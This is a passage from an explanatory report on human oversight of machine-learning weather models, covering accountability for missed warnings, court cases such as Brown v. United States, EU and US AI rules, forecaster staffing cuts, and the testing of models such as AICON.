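One argument for taking people out of routine products is speed. At The Weather Company, human editing added at least two hours between the model run and the published forecast. If new guidance arrives every hour, two newer runs may be ready by the time the edited one appears. Automatic forecasts also avoid mismatches at office boundaries and free forecasters to focus on dangerous weather. One Weather Company forecaster said that finishing the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country took up to two hours before the change and about 30 minutes after it. Another found it hard to believe that their earlier edits had improved the forecast less than they had thought.

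Automatic forecasts can be more accurate too. In a blog post, the atmospheric scientist Mass (2018) compared forecasts for Denver, Seattle and Washington, DC. The official forecast was not among the four best in any of the three cities, over either the previous month or year. Mass noted that the leading private forecasters had "essentially taken the human out of the loop" for nearly all forecasts. But The Weather Channel, one of the leaders, got its forecasts from The Weather Company, where forecasters were still on the loop. The private companies may also have been more accurate because they combined and corrected models better. Rose and colleagues likewise attribute much of their improvement to a new forecast system introduced at the same time.

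One objection is that forecasters would lose practice. A Weather Company forecaster feared that letting the model drive most of the forecast would make forecasters lazy, and called this "meteorological cancer", the phrase Snellman had used in 1977. The other objection is that errors can reach the public before anyone notices them. A colleague had heard that the new system forecast winds of only 10 to 20 miles per hour at Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, as Tropical Storm Ana came ashore. The story is second-hand, but the Blend's forecast for Melissa went wrong in the same way. A routine product can stop being routine within a day, and the program that writes it may not flag the change.

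Managers could also use the time automation saves to cut posts instead of giving forecasters more time for severe weather, which may tempt a short-staffed service. The US National Weather Service lost about 15% of its staff to federal cuts in 2025, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026). Stuart and colleagues argue that greater automation requires more experts to build, use and repair the technology, so the savings may be smaller than managers expect.

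A weather service can settle much of this product by product if it stores the automatic version of each forecast with the edited one and scores both. It should score dangerous days separately, because they barely affect a yearly average. If forecasters' edits to next week's temperatures help on neither ordinary nor dangerous days, there is little reason to delay the forecast for editing. If the edits help only when a storm is near, forecasters can stay on the loop and step in at those times, provided they can see the current forecast well enough to recognize them.

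## Who answers for a forecast

The weather service issues a forecast under its own name, whether a forecaster edits it or only watches it go out. Some forecasters fear they will have to answer for model errors they could not have found. How far that fear is justified depends on what "answer for" means. A person can help cause an error, have a duty to explain it, take the blame for it, or be legally liable for it. These responsibilities often fall on different people.

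### A missed flood warning

Suppose a weather service buys a machine-learning rainfall model from a company. At 9 pm the model forecasts 20 millimetres of rain overnight in the hills above a town. The forecaster on duty accepts the forecast and issues no flood warning. By 3 am, 90 millimetres have fallen, the river has burst its banks and two people have drowned.

The model and the forecaster both helped cause the missing warning, because a better forecast or a more sceptical forecaster would have prevented the mistake. Managers also contributed when they chose the model and decided how many people would work that night. Finding one of these causes does not settle who deserves blame.

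Blame depends on what each person could have known and done. If rain gauges in the hills had recorded 50 millimetres by 11 pm and the forecaster had time to look, failing to warn was a serious mistake. If the gauges had failed and every available model forecast 20 millimetres, not warning was a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Any blame would then lie with whoever left the service without working gauges, though it may be that no one is to blame.

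| | Forecaster | Weather service | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part in causing the error | Accepted the forecast | Chose the model and staffed the shift | Built the model |
| Duty to explain | What they saw and why they did not warn | Why it relied on the model and what it will change | How the model failed, as far as the contract requires |
| Fair grounds for blame | Ignoring evidence they had time to act on | Giving the forecaster no way to check | Concealing or neglecting a known fault |
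| Liability to victims in the US | Normally none for a federal employee | Probably none for a federal service | Depends on state law and the facts |

The forecaster in the last row is unlikely to have to pay damages personally, because US law normally makes the government the defendant when somebody sues over a federal employee's work. The government has a strong defence against such claims.

### Brown v. United States

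On 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after hearing a National Weather Service forecast of good weather. The service broadcast a gale warning at 5 am the next day, when the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back. At 11 am it was forecasting winds of 40 to 50 knots, but the *Sea Fever* was meeting winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* sank and three of its crew died. The storm also swept a man off the *Sea Fever*.

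The families sued for negligence, seeking $3.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths Prompt Suit*. Their case rested on a weather buoy near the fishing grounds that had been sending erratic wind readings since September. The national centre had therefore stopped passing the readings to forecasters, and nobody had repaired the buoy. An expert witness testified that correct readings would have let the service forecast the storm in time for the boats to get home. Tauro (1984), in *Brown v. United States*, found the government liable. He reasoned that once the service was running and mariners relied on it, the government had to run the service with due care.

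The government appealed and won. US law bars claims over a "discretionary function", roughly a decision that involves a policy choice, such as how to spend a limited budget. The bar applies even if officials abused their discretion. Aldrich (1986), in *Honour Brown, et al., Plaintiffs, Appellees, v. United States of America*, assumed for the sake of argument that leaving the buoy unrepaired was unreasonable, and still ruled for the government. He wrote that the government offers every service for somebody to use, so if reliance were enough to create a duty of care, the bar would protect the government only against people who did not use the service. He called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability", and argued that judges would also have to decide how many buoys, computers and staff a forecast needs.

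The families had relied on a 1955 Supreme Court case, *Indian Towing*, in which the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark while its official list still advertised it. The Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. Aldrich thought the families' case was different because the Weather Service had never told the fishermen that the buoy was reporting the wind. They relied on the forecast, which combined many inputs. Judge Pettine, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, relied largely on this distinction.

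The buoy seems the closer comparison for a learned model. Choosing the model, or leaving a known fault in place until the next upgrade, is a decision about resources and methods. The families also argued that the service should have told mariners it had stopped using the buoy's wind data, but Aldrich replied that a policy of not announcing such changes was also discretionary. On that reasoning, nobody could sue the service for failing to announce that it had switched to a learned model.

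The result might be different if a service marked a forecast "checked by a forecaster" when nobody had looked at it. The service would be misstating a fact that people might rely on, much as the official list did with the dark lighthouse. A court could still reject the claim, but *Brown* would not settle it.

*Brown* binds only the federal courts in one region, and Aldrich acknowledged that another appeals court had recently taken a stricter view of the government's duty when it marks a hazard at sea. But other courts have reached similar conclusions about weather warnings. The U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters Inc v. United States* cites a 2001 ruling that protected the National Weather Service after it failed to warn of riptides. The Supreme Court declined to review either that ruling or *Brown*.

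A government that wins on this ground does not have to show that its forecast was any good. The government disputed that the buoy had contributed to the bad forecast, and Aldrich never decided the question. Where the law blocks a claim for damages, the public has to get an explanation another way, such as through a published review or questions from legislators.

The bar covers federal agencies and their employees, so the company in the flood example could not use it directly. The victims' families would still have to show that the company owed them a duty, even though it sold its model to the weather service, not to them. The company would probably point out that a trained forecaster had reviewed and accepted the output.

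### Criminal investigations in Europe

European prosecutors have sometimes pursued individuals. In July 2021, floods killed more than 130 people in the Ahr valley in western Germany. Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the district's chief administrator and a member of his crisis team for negligent homicide, on suspicion of warning and evacuating people too late. They closed the case in April 2024 without charges because they could not prove that faster action would have saved lives.

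It is often hard to prove that a missed warning caused a particular person's death. Suppose an earlier warning would have persuaded 60% of residents to leave. It would almost certainly have saved lives, but there is a 40% chance that any particular victim would have stayed, which is far too much doubt for a criminal conviction over that person's death.

The L'Aquila case in Italy went further, though it concerned an earthquake. A week before the earthquake of April 2009, which killed about 300 people, six scientists and a senior civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, met to discuss a series of tremors. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis, who had reassured the public, and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court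 confirmed these rulings in 2015.

Neither case involved AI, and legal systems differ too much to infer from either what would happen to a forecaster elsewhere. But investigators in both looked at people who had advised or warned the public. In the flood example, a similar investigation would look at the forecaster and the local emergency manager before the engineers who trained the model. De Bernardinis's conviction also suggests that telling people they are safe can carry more legal risk than failing to predict the disaster.

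### Do rules on high-risk AI cover weather forecasting?

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify by being a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, or by having one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act.

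The EU AI Act's *Annex III*, which lists high-risk uses of AI, does not include weather forecasting or public warnings. The closest entries are safety components used in running road traffic, digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, and systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch emergency services. A program that a fire service used to decide where to send its crews would therefore be high-risk, but a weather model would not become high-risk just by supplying that program with rainfall forecasts.

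The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists as high-risk a system that links water levels to the control of locks to protect a road during a flood, and one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. A system that warns a power grid's operators of a likely outage is not high-risk, because the operators decide what to do and have other safeguards. By this logic, a rainfall model that only advises a forecaster falls outside the high-risk rules, while a system that used the model's output to close a flooded road automatically could fall inside them.

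The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the Commission would also count a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if nobody intended it for safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There is still time to settle the question, since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on Annex III systems.

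Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover much of what makes oversight meaningful, but neither article guarantees a forecaster a second, independent forecast to compare with the first.

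US federal rules could apply to a weather service more directly. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as health or public safety. The memorandum's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes safety-critical functions of emergency services but not weather forecasting. The list is not exhaustive, so whether a forecasting model is high-impact depends on how forecasters use it.

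MeriTalk reported that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, described its learned models as guidance for forecasters when it launched them. A learned model is probably a principal basis for a flood warning if the forecaster approves its rainfall total without looking at anything else, but no single learned model is likely to be one if the forecaster writes the warning from radar, gauges and several models.

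In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) applies the same definition to recruitment. He writes that an AI output can be the principal basis for a decision "even where a human formally approves the result", and advises agencies to ask what actually justified the decision. Kupor directs the government's personnel office, and his guidance does not bind weather forecasters, but its reasoning applies easily to their work.

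For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review an assessment of its likely effects, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

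NOAA belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose chief information officer must approve every AI system before use (Epley, 2025, *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*). Staff must also record each use and its risk classification in a central inventory. In September 2025 the department had not yet written its own definition of high-impact AI. It publishes an inventory of its AI uses, now called the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* because a September 2026 executive order changed the government's term for AI.

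### One authoritative voice for warnings

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, holds that national weather services should be the authoritative voice for warnings in their own countries, mainly because conflicting forecasts can delay people from acting. If the national service warns of a flood while a popular app shows light rain, some people will wait to see which is right and may wait too long to leave.

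The principle also helps with accountability, because the public knows which institution to question afterwards. It applies whatever kind of model the service uses. A service that issues a warning based on a company's model must still explain the warning itself, even if it depends on the company for some of the answers.

But being the authoritative voice does not make a weather service more accurate, as DeepMind's hurricane tracks showed in 2025. Residents still have good reason to follow the official warning, since mixed messages waste time, but the service's authority is no reason for it to discount a better forecast when deciding what to say.

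### Does a forecaster's signature secure accountability?

Weather services could promise that a forecaster will approve every warning before it goes out. The public would then know who made the final decision, but accountability also requires that the forecaster can explain the decision and that others can judge it fairly.

Suppose a forecaster has to approve 240 local forecasts in an eight-hour shift. That leaves two minutes for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes six minutes, the forecaster can check at most 80 and must either sign the other 160 unchecked or hold them back. If the forecaster signs them and one of those places floods without a warning, the signature would show who approved the forecast but very little about why the warning was missing.

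The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the public discussion centred on their mistakes.

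The worry is well founded for forecasters who approve output they cannot check, but much weaker for hurricane specialists, who can check and change theirs. Elish's argument applies to people blamed for outcomes they had little control over, so it gives no reason to excuse a forecaster who had the evidence and the time to act on it.

A named official can also be useful without having had full control of the forecast. The forecaster in the flood example can issue a late warning at 11 pm, when the first gauge readings arrive. The next day, the forecaster can tell investigators that the display showed only the model's average, which hid the one in ten ensemble members with extreme rain. Perhaps nobody else knows this, and the service can then fix the display before the next storm. The forecaster can also explain how they interpreted the screen, which a program that stores its contents cannot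 record.

Whether people will give such accounts depends on what happens to them afterwards. A forecaster who expects to take all the blame has good reason to say as little as possible. Institutions can be frank about their errors, as the National Hurricane Center was when its report on 2025 recorded both the forecasts it got wrong and the model that outperformed it. But it is easier to be frank about average errors over a season than about errors on a single night when people died.

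The US rules on high-impact AI require an official to accept a system's risk before anyone uses it, which suggests a better use of signatures. In the flood example, a manager would have read an independent reviewer's concerns and then signed for the decision to rely on the company's model. The forecaster would have signed only for how they used it that night, so each would answer for a decision they had actually made. This works only if the manager could have refused, since otherwise the manager becomes the crumple zone instead of the forecaster.

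### What the public has said

The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* (2026) reports on its survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. Around 80% said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, and around 40% with possible future forecasts from AI. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reports that 30% were very confident in the traditional method and 11% in machine learning. Its totals for overall confidence are higher, at 87.7% and 49.4%, but the gap is about the same.

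About 78% of respondents thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and about 45% thought AI forecasts would be. With so many respondents, chance alone can't explain the gap, but part of it reflects unfamiliarity. According to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, around a fifth of respondents said they did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, against less than 1% for physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are roughly 79% for physics-based forecasts and 56% for AI, which narrows the gap from 33 points to about 23. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", because most people have had no chance to see how AI forecasts perform.

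The reported survey questions compared physics-based models with machine-learning models, so they don't directly measure support for keeping forecasters in charge. A physics-based forecast can reach a phone without a forecaster seeing it, and a forecaster can check a machine-learning forecast. Some respondents may have taken "AI" to mean that no person would be involved. Others may have rated physics-based models with the Met Office's familiar forecasts in mind, which its meteorologists help produce.

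A survey could test whether people want a human in charge by describing one of four forecasts, chosen at random, to each respondent. The forecast would come from either a physics-based or a machine-learning model, with or without a forecaster's check. If the check raised confidence equally for both kinds of model, that would mean people value the forecaster whatever the technology. The survey could also tell some respondents that the check takes two minutes.

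## What a weather service must provide for oversight to work

To oversee a model meaningfully, forecasters need information, skill, time, authority and something independent to compare it with, and a forecaster on shift can supply few of these alone. The weather service has to test a model before relying on it, maintain the independent comparison, train and employ enough people, and find out when the model changes. All of this costs money, and some of it delays the use of a better forecast.

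### Trying a model out first

The German forecasters compared AICON with ICON and other models almost daily for six months. Göcke and colleagues wanted to give them time to learn how AICON behaved and to collect comments for further development. The service now bases its weather warnings partly on AICON's forecasts.

The forecasters found AICON useful and about as good as ICON for temperature, wind, pressure and rain. They also found that it tended to underestimate strong winds, sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains on rainfall, and handled rain along fronts better than showers and thunderstorms. They noticed that its charts were smoother than ICON's, and the developers confirmed this by separately measuring the fine detail in both models and finding less of it in AICON.

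More than three days ahead, AICON produces unrealistically heavy rain at fixed points along coastlines, including those of the Mediterranean. An early version of AIFS had a similar problem, which ECMWF fixed by giving soil moisture less weight in training. The forecasters' trial of AICON was unlikely to reveal the fault because they mostly checked shorter forecasts for central Europe. The developers' comparison with satellite estimates of rainfall does show it. Daily use by forecasters therefore can't replace systematic verification over the whole area and length of the forecast.

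The forecasters tested AICON in the harder half of the year, because its advantage over ICON near the ground was smaller in winter than in summer. But they did not see how it performed in a heatwave or a season of summer thunderstorms. The developers ran the model on past weather from March to September 2025, which completed a full year of scores but gave the forecasters no extra experience of using it on shift.

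The developers also measured how much the forecasts jump from run to run, a problem that had worried American forecasters. They used the flip-flop index, which in its simplest form adds up every move away from the eventual outcome. Suppose successive forecasts of Thursday's wind are 16, 12, 14 and 10 metres per second, and the actual wind is 10. Only the move from 12 to 14 is away from 10, so the index is 2. In April 2026 AICON had a significantly lower index than ICON for wind, humidity, pressure and rain. Some of this steadiness may come from AICON's smoother charts, which have fewer sharp features that can shift between runs.

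The trial probably had little influence on the first version's design. The developers had already chosen its training method, and they ran the same version from September to February. The forecasters' complaints about weak extremes may have more effect on later versions, because the developers have made extremes a priority.

If one forecaster spent an hour a day on the comparison, the six months took only about 180 hours of work. Delaying a model's use can be a bigger drawback than that work. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett explains that the US National Hurricane Center and its partners tested learned models before using any for operational decisions in 2025. Trusting Google DeepMind's model earlier would probably have improved that year's track forecasts.

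But the Center was also evaluating AIFS, which was poor at forecasting hurricane strength. A forecaster who immediately trusted every new model would have taken on AIFS's errors along with DeepMind's accuracy. A service can benefit from a good new model sooner by giving it a small weight early and raising that weight as results come in.

The Met Office runs upgrades alongside its existing system before they go live, and does not yet use learned models routinely in its forecasts. Researchers at American testbeds can also measure how a new product affects the people using it, which such a comparison leaves out. Stuart and colleagues describe an experiment with very rapidly updating radar in which forecasters rated their own mental workload. In later discussions, the forecasters suggested ways to avoid overload, such as having a program track trends or dividing the work differently. Learned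 models need the same kind of test, because a service can now produce a thousand forecasts of one hurricane, far more than a forecaster can examine one by one.

Stuart and colleagues also want developers to sit with forecasters while they work, and managers to shadow forecasters occasionally. A developer who watches a night shift may discover that forecasters never open a map the developer built for them.

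### Keeping physics-based models and observations

The main argument for switching off physics-based models is cost. One start-up founder told Martin and Lin that learned models are nearly as accurate as physics-based ones and cost tens of thousands of times less. A service with a shrinking budget will reasonably ask why it should keep paying for the slower model, especially where it is also less accurate. It could spend the savings on forecasters or weather stations.

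When a speaker at an ECMWF lecture asked whether AI would stay in a niche or replace traditional models, Penny Endersby, chief executive of the Met Office, was the only person in the audience to suggest replacement. But in a later interview, ECMWF's *AI weather forecasts can't stand alone for now* (about March 2024), she said that "for now, we can't switch off the physical model", though she thought services might eventually do so. One open question for her was how long a learned model has to run before anyone can be confident about its forecasts of extremes.

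Later results have answered only part of that question. Learned ensembles have done well on record heat, but several learned models still underestimate the intensity of strong tropical cyclones. AICON did this with Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026, as did ICON to a lesser degree. Göcke and colleagues found that AICON's early track forecasts were better than ICON's, but once the typhoon was strengthening rapidly, part of AICON's track lay outside the range of ICON's ensemble. A forecaster with both models could at least see that they disagreed.

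Several learned models are a poorer substitute for a physics-based one than you might expect from their number, because most of them were trained on ERA5. The head of a private weather company complained to Martin and Lin that they were all training on the "same damn data set". Because ERA5 underestimates the strongest hurricane winds, five models trained on it might all forecast a storm that is too weak. AICON was trained on ICON-DREAM, so it is more independent of the other learned models but less independent of the physics-based ICON.

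Services have options between keeping a physics-based model as it is and switching it off. Doubling the distance between its grid points cuts the computing to about an eighth, because there are a quarter as many points and the model can take time steps twice as long. The coarser version could still show whether a learned model had the large-scale weather pattern wrong, but it would be less useful for local wind and rain. Several countries could also share one model, as ECMWF's members already do, but if they all gave up their own, they would lose the variety that Endersby values. The Met Office blends ECMWF's forecasts with its own because different models add information.

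Before deciding whether to keep its physics-based model, a service could withhold the model's output from a randomly chosen half of its practice shifts and count how many errors forecasters catch with and without it. If they catch just as many without it, the case for keeping the model as a check is weak, although the service may still need the model to make the analysis.

Cutting observations is riskier, because forecasters and both kinds of model depend on them. *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (Pillion, 2025) reports that the US government reduced its balloon launches in March 2025. The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared this to removing bolts from a steel building when nobody knows how many can come out before the structure weakens.

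A year later, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, though the local office had forecast no chance of tornadoes that evening. One tore through buildings in Ottawa, Kansas. Dineen (2026) writes in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* that several missed or late balloon launches in the region that morning could have contributed to the faulty forecast. A weather service spokesperson said that model performance "shows no evidence of degradation".

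Both statements may be true. It is hard to establish why a single forecast failed, and the missing balloons may have made no difference. The models' average performance can't show whether the balloons mattered, because losing a few would barely change a national average but could still leave the models without data on the moisture that fed one afternoon's storms. Comparing models would not necessarily have helped, since they may all have lacked the same data.

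Companies could launch some of the missing balloons, but the government would probably still have to pay for them. One of Martin and Lin's interviewees said firms selling such observations have basically one customer per country.

### Training and practice

In 2022, Stuart and colleagues called for a revision of the US government's standard for hiring meteorologists, which was then 30 years old. They want students to learn programming, statistics and how to use ensembles, as well as how developers build AI models and where those models are weak. They also expect forecasters to stay expert at analysing current weather in detail, so that they can recognise unrealistic output when an event lies outside a model's training data.

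These two kinds of knowledge take very different amounts of time to acquire. Several American forecasters believed that AI products keep learning after release, a misconception that a short lesson would correct. Learning to judge whether a forecast storm is likely takes years. A service that replaces courses on the atmosphere with courses on neural networks could leave its forecasters knowing how the model works but unable to tell when it is wrong.

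Many university lecturers would be teaching material they never formally studied. Stuart and colleagues want students to spend more time making real forecasts and employers to share the teaching. The Met Office already sends staff on data science courses, but it gives no evidence that the courses help forecasters catch more errors. That would be hard to show without recording the errors they catch now.

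The evidence for practising without guidance is better, at least for short-range forecasts, because the Canadian forecasters in Project Phoenix did so well without model charts. But if a service with 2,000 meteorologists gave each of them five days of practice a year, it would use 10,000 working days, or about 45 full-time posts. A service could start with the forecasters who issue warnings, because an uncaught error in a warning does the most harm.

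Forecasters also need to know how their changes turned out. Stuart and colleagues recommend giving each forecaster their own results privately, with no consequences for their career, and publishing only anonymous totals for each office. This would weaken the incentive Snellman described to leave guidance unchanged, and should make forecasters more willing to report what they missed.

### Enough people to do the checking

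The US National Weather Service has been introducing learned models with a smaller staff. About 564 of its employees left between January and April 2025, according to a Commerce Department count reported in EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). Some offices could no longer staff every hour of the day. The other figures in the table come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Commerce Department's total is in GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

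| Organisation | Period | Staff before | Staff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | January to April 2025 | 4,369 | About 3,805, before any hiring | −13% |
| NOAA, its parent agency | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 12,441 | 9,984 | −20% |
| Commerce Department | December 2024 to January 2026 | 48,804 | 41,606 | −15% |

The weather service was already short of people at the start of 2025, when its staff union counted more than 600 vacancies, according to Good Morning America. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General wrote in its *Acting IG Letter to 11 House Members* that it had highlighted staffing problems every year since fiscal 2023, and that vacancy rates had not improved even when funding rose.

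Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disputed that there was a shortage. According to Sen. Cantwell's office, he told Congress in June 2025 that fewer than 130 of the service's 2,100 meteorologists had taken early retirement. That figure is consistent with the larger total, which covers all staff and all types of departure. But his statement that the service was at "full capacity" is hard to reconcile with the offices that could not stay open all night.

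The government has since been rehiring. *Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed* (Dance, Jones and Graff, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the government had hired more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in six months and was recruiting another 206. In early April the service still had about 300 fewer of these specialists than in late 2024, according to an extract from the same article in Deborah Ross' *National Weather Service Struggling Due to Trump's Recklessness*. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats question NWS about staffing shortages caused by DOGE firings* reported that an official told Congress every forecast office was operating.

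Headcount can recover faster than experience. CBS News describes hundreds of the new posts as entry-level. Suppose a network of offices has 100 forecasters with an average of 15 years' experience, and 13 of them leave with 25 years each. If 13 beginners replace them, the average falls to under 12 years. The beginners will also have fewer senior colleagues to learn from while the models are changing quickly.

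It is unclear how much the staff shortages have affected warnings. Scripps News reports that after the deadly flood in Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025, staff told federal investigators that vacancies had not affected their ability to forecast the flood, issue alerts or support local officials. They had some reason to defend their work, but they were also best placed to know. The investigators noted that nobody had assessed the risk of leaving the posts empty. These included the job of coordinating warnings with local officials, which the service did not fill until November.

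None of the official accounts lists AI as a cause of the job losses. GAO attributes the government-wide cuts to presidential directives, which led agencies to offer incentives to resign, dismiss staff and restrict hiring. Lutnick came closest to linking AI to the cuts. *Commerce Secretary Grilled on NOAA Staffing Shortages* (Daniel, 2025) reports that, when asked about empty posts, he described a system in which meteorologists would forecast from central locations and cover for one another. He said the idea of having three people at a regional office would soon be "laughable". He promised more AI at the same hearings, but to make warnings earlier and more accurate. The technology he connected with staffing was remote access to data.

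The Federal Aviation Administration was similarly vague about the meteorologists who support air traffic control. It cited "advances in technology that create efficiencies in meteorology" to justify a plan that would probably include 64 of them, according to Government Executive (2025). GAO had asked the agency to identify the safety risks of its current staffing, but reports that it had not done so by June 2026. Officials are already using technology to justify new staffing plans, even though AI did not cause the losses of 2025.

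Central forecasting could improve oversight, because a rested specialist in another state may check a model better than an exhausted local forecaster covering two jobs. But the specialist may not know which road floods first, and one team's mistake could affect many areas. Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins*, describes a service that is reorganising and changing its forecasting operations while it hires. If warnings get better or worse, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

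### Control over the model

A service that builds its own model can inspect it, retrain it and decide when to change it. Building one has become affordable. The training runs that Göcke and colleagues list for AICON add up to about 2,900 processor-hours, or 15 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, they would cost less than $6,000. That excludes staff, abandoned experiments and the far larger cost of producing ICON-DREAM. The German service also saved work by using Anemoi, free software that ECMWF and European weather services develop together, and contributed code to it.

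Owning the model doesn't make every fault easy to investigate. Running AICON twice from the same starting point may give slightly different forecasts, because the service decided that exact repeatability, which physics-based models normally offer, would take too much computing. After a missed warning, investigators would need the saved output from that night, since a new run might not exactly match what the forecaster saw. The service packages the model with all its supporting software, so it can at least restore the right version.

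A company's model can be more accurate than anything a weather service has built, as DeepMind's was for hurricane tracks. Refusing to use it would protect the service's independence but give the public less accurate forecasts. The US service kept some independence while using a company's model by retraining DeepMind's GraphCast to make AIGFS. Where a service can't do this, its contract with the company has to provide some of the control that ownership would have given.

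| What the service needs from the company | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Notice of each update, and a period with both versions running | Forecasters keep correcting a fault that the company has removed |
| A list of the training data | The service tests the model on storms it has already learned from |
| Reports of faults that other customers find | Each service discovers the same fault in its own bad forecast |
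| The right to run a fixed copy for a time | The model disappears in the middle of a storm season |
| Enough access to retrain or adjust the model | Forecasts get worse when the service changes its analysis |

The correction to AIFS in August 2026 shows why forecasters need notice of model updates. Suppose a model forecasts hurricanes 15 knots too weak and forecasters have learned to add 15. An update then cuts the error by two-thirds, to 5 knots. Forecasters who don't know about the update will keep adding 15, and their forecasts will be 10 knots too strong.

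A weather service also risks losing access to a company's product. Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the service had allocated about $2.7 million over four years to software that translates its forecasts and warnings into other languages. When the company's contract expired in March 2025, translations stopped briefly until the service signed a new one. A forecast model supplied under the same kind of contract could become unavailable in the same way. Slow contract approval may make such interruptions more likely. Daniel reports that Lutnick was personally reviewing every NOAA contract worth more than $100,000, and one senator said that 5,700 of the agency's contracts were due to expire in 2025.

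Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, so a weather service may never see everything it wants. One private-sector meteorologist suggested to Martin and Lin that the field needs an "underwriter's lab" for AI, like the independent laboratories that test electrical goods for safety. Such a laboratory could run a confidential model on storms the company had withheld from training, and publish the results but not the code. It would need funding and would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, but one shared test would cost less than separate tests by every weather service.

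### Services that depend on other countries' models

Many countries have never run their own global model. Endersby said that ECMWF's forecasts matter even more to them than to countries like Britain. Learned models could reduce their dependence on models built elsewhere. A weather service that could never afford a supercomputer may be able to run a learned model on one graphics processor. Its forecasters can also download AICON's output, which the German service publishes for free, and compare it with other models.

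Such a service would still depend on others for the analysis that starts the forecast and the reanalysis used to train the model. It might also have little bargaining power with a company, and little warning if a free product ended. When ECMWF stopped running outside developers' models in real time in May 2026, any service relying on those runs had to find another source.

But a small service can check a model without owning it or seeing its code if it has its own measurements. Twenty rain gauges read every day through a four-month rainy season give about 2,400 comparisons for each model. Neighbouring gauges often record the same storm, so the comparisons are not all independent, but they could still show which model regularly misses heavy rain in the hills. In parts of Africa where gauges are sparse, a donor might do more for oversight by paying people to maintain gauges than by paying for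 a national AI model.
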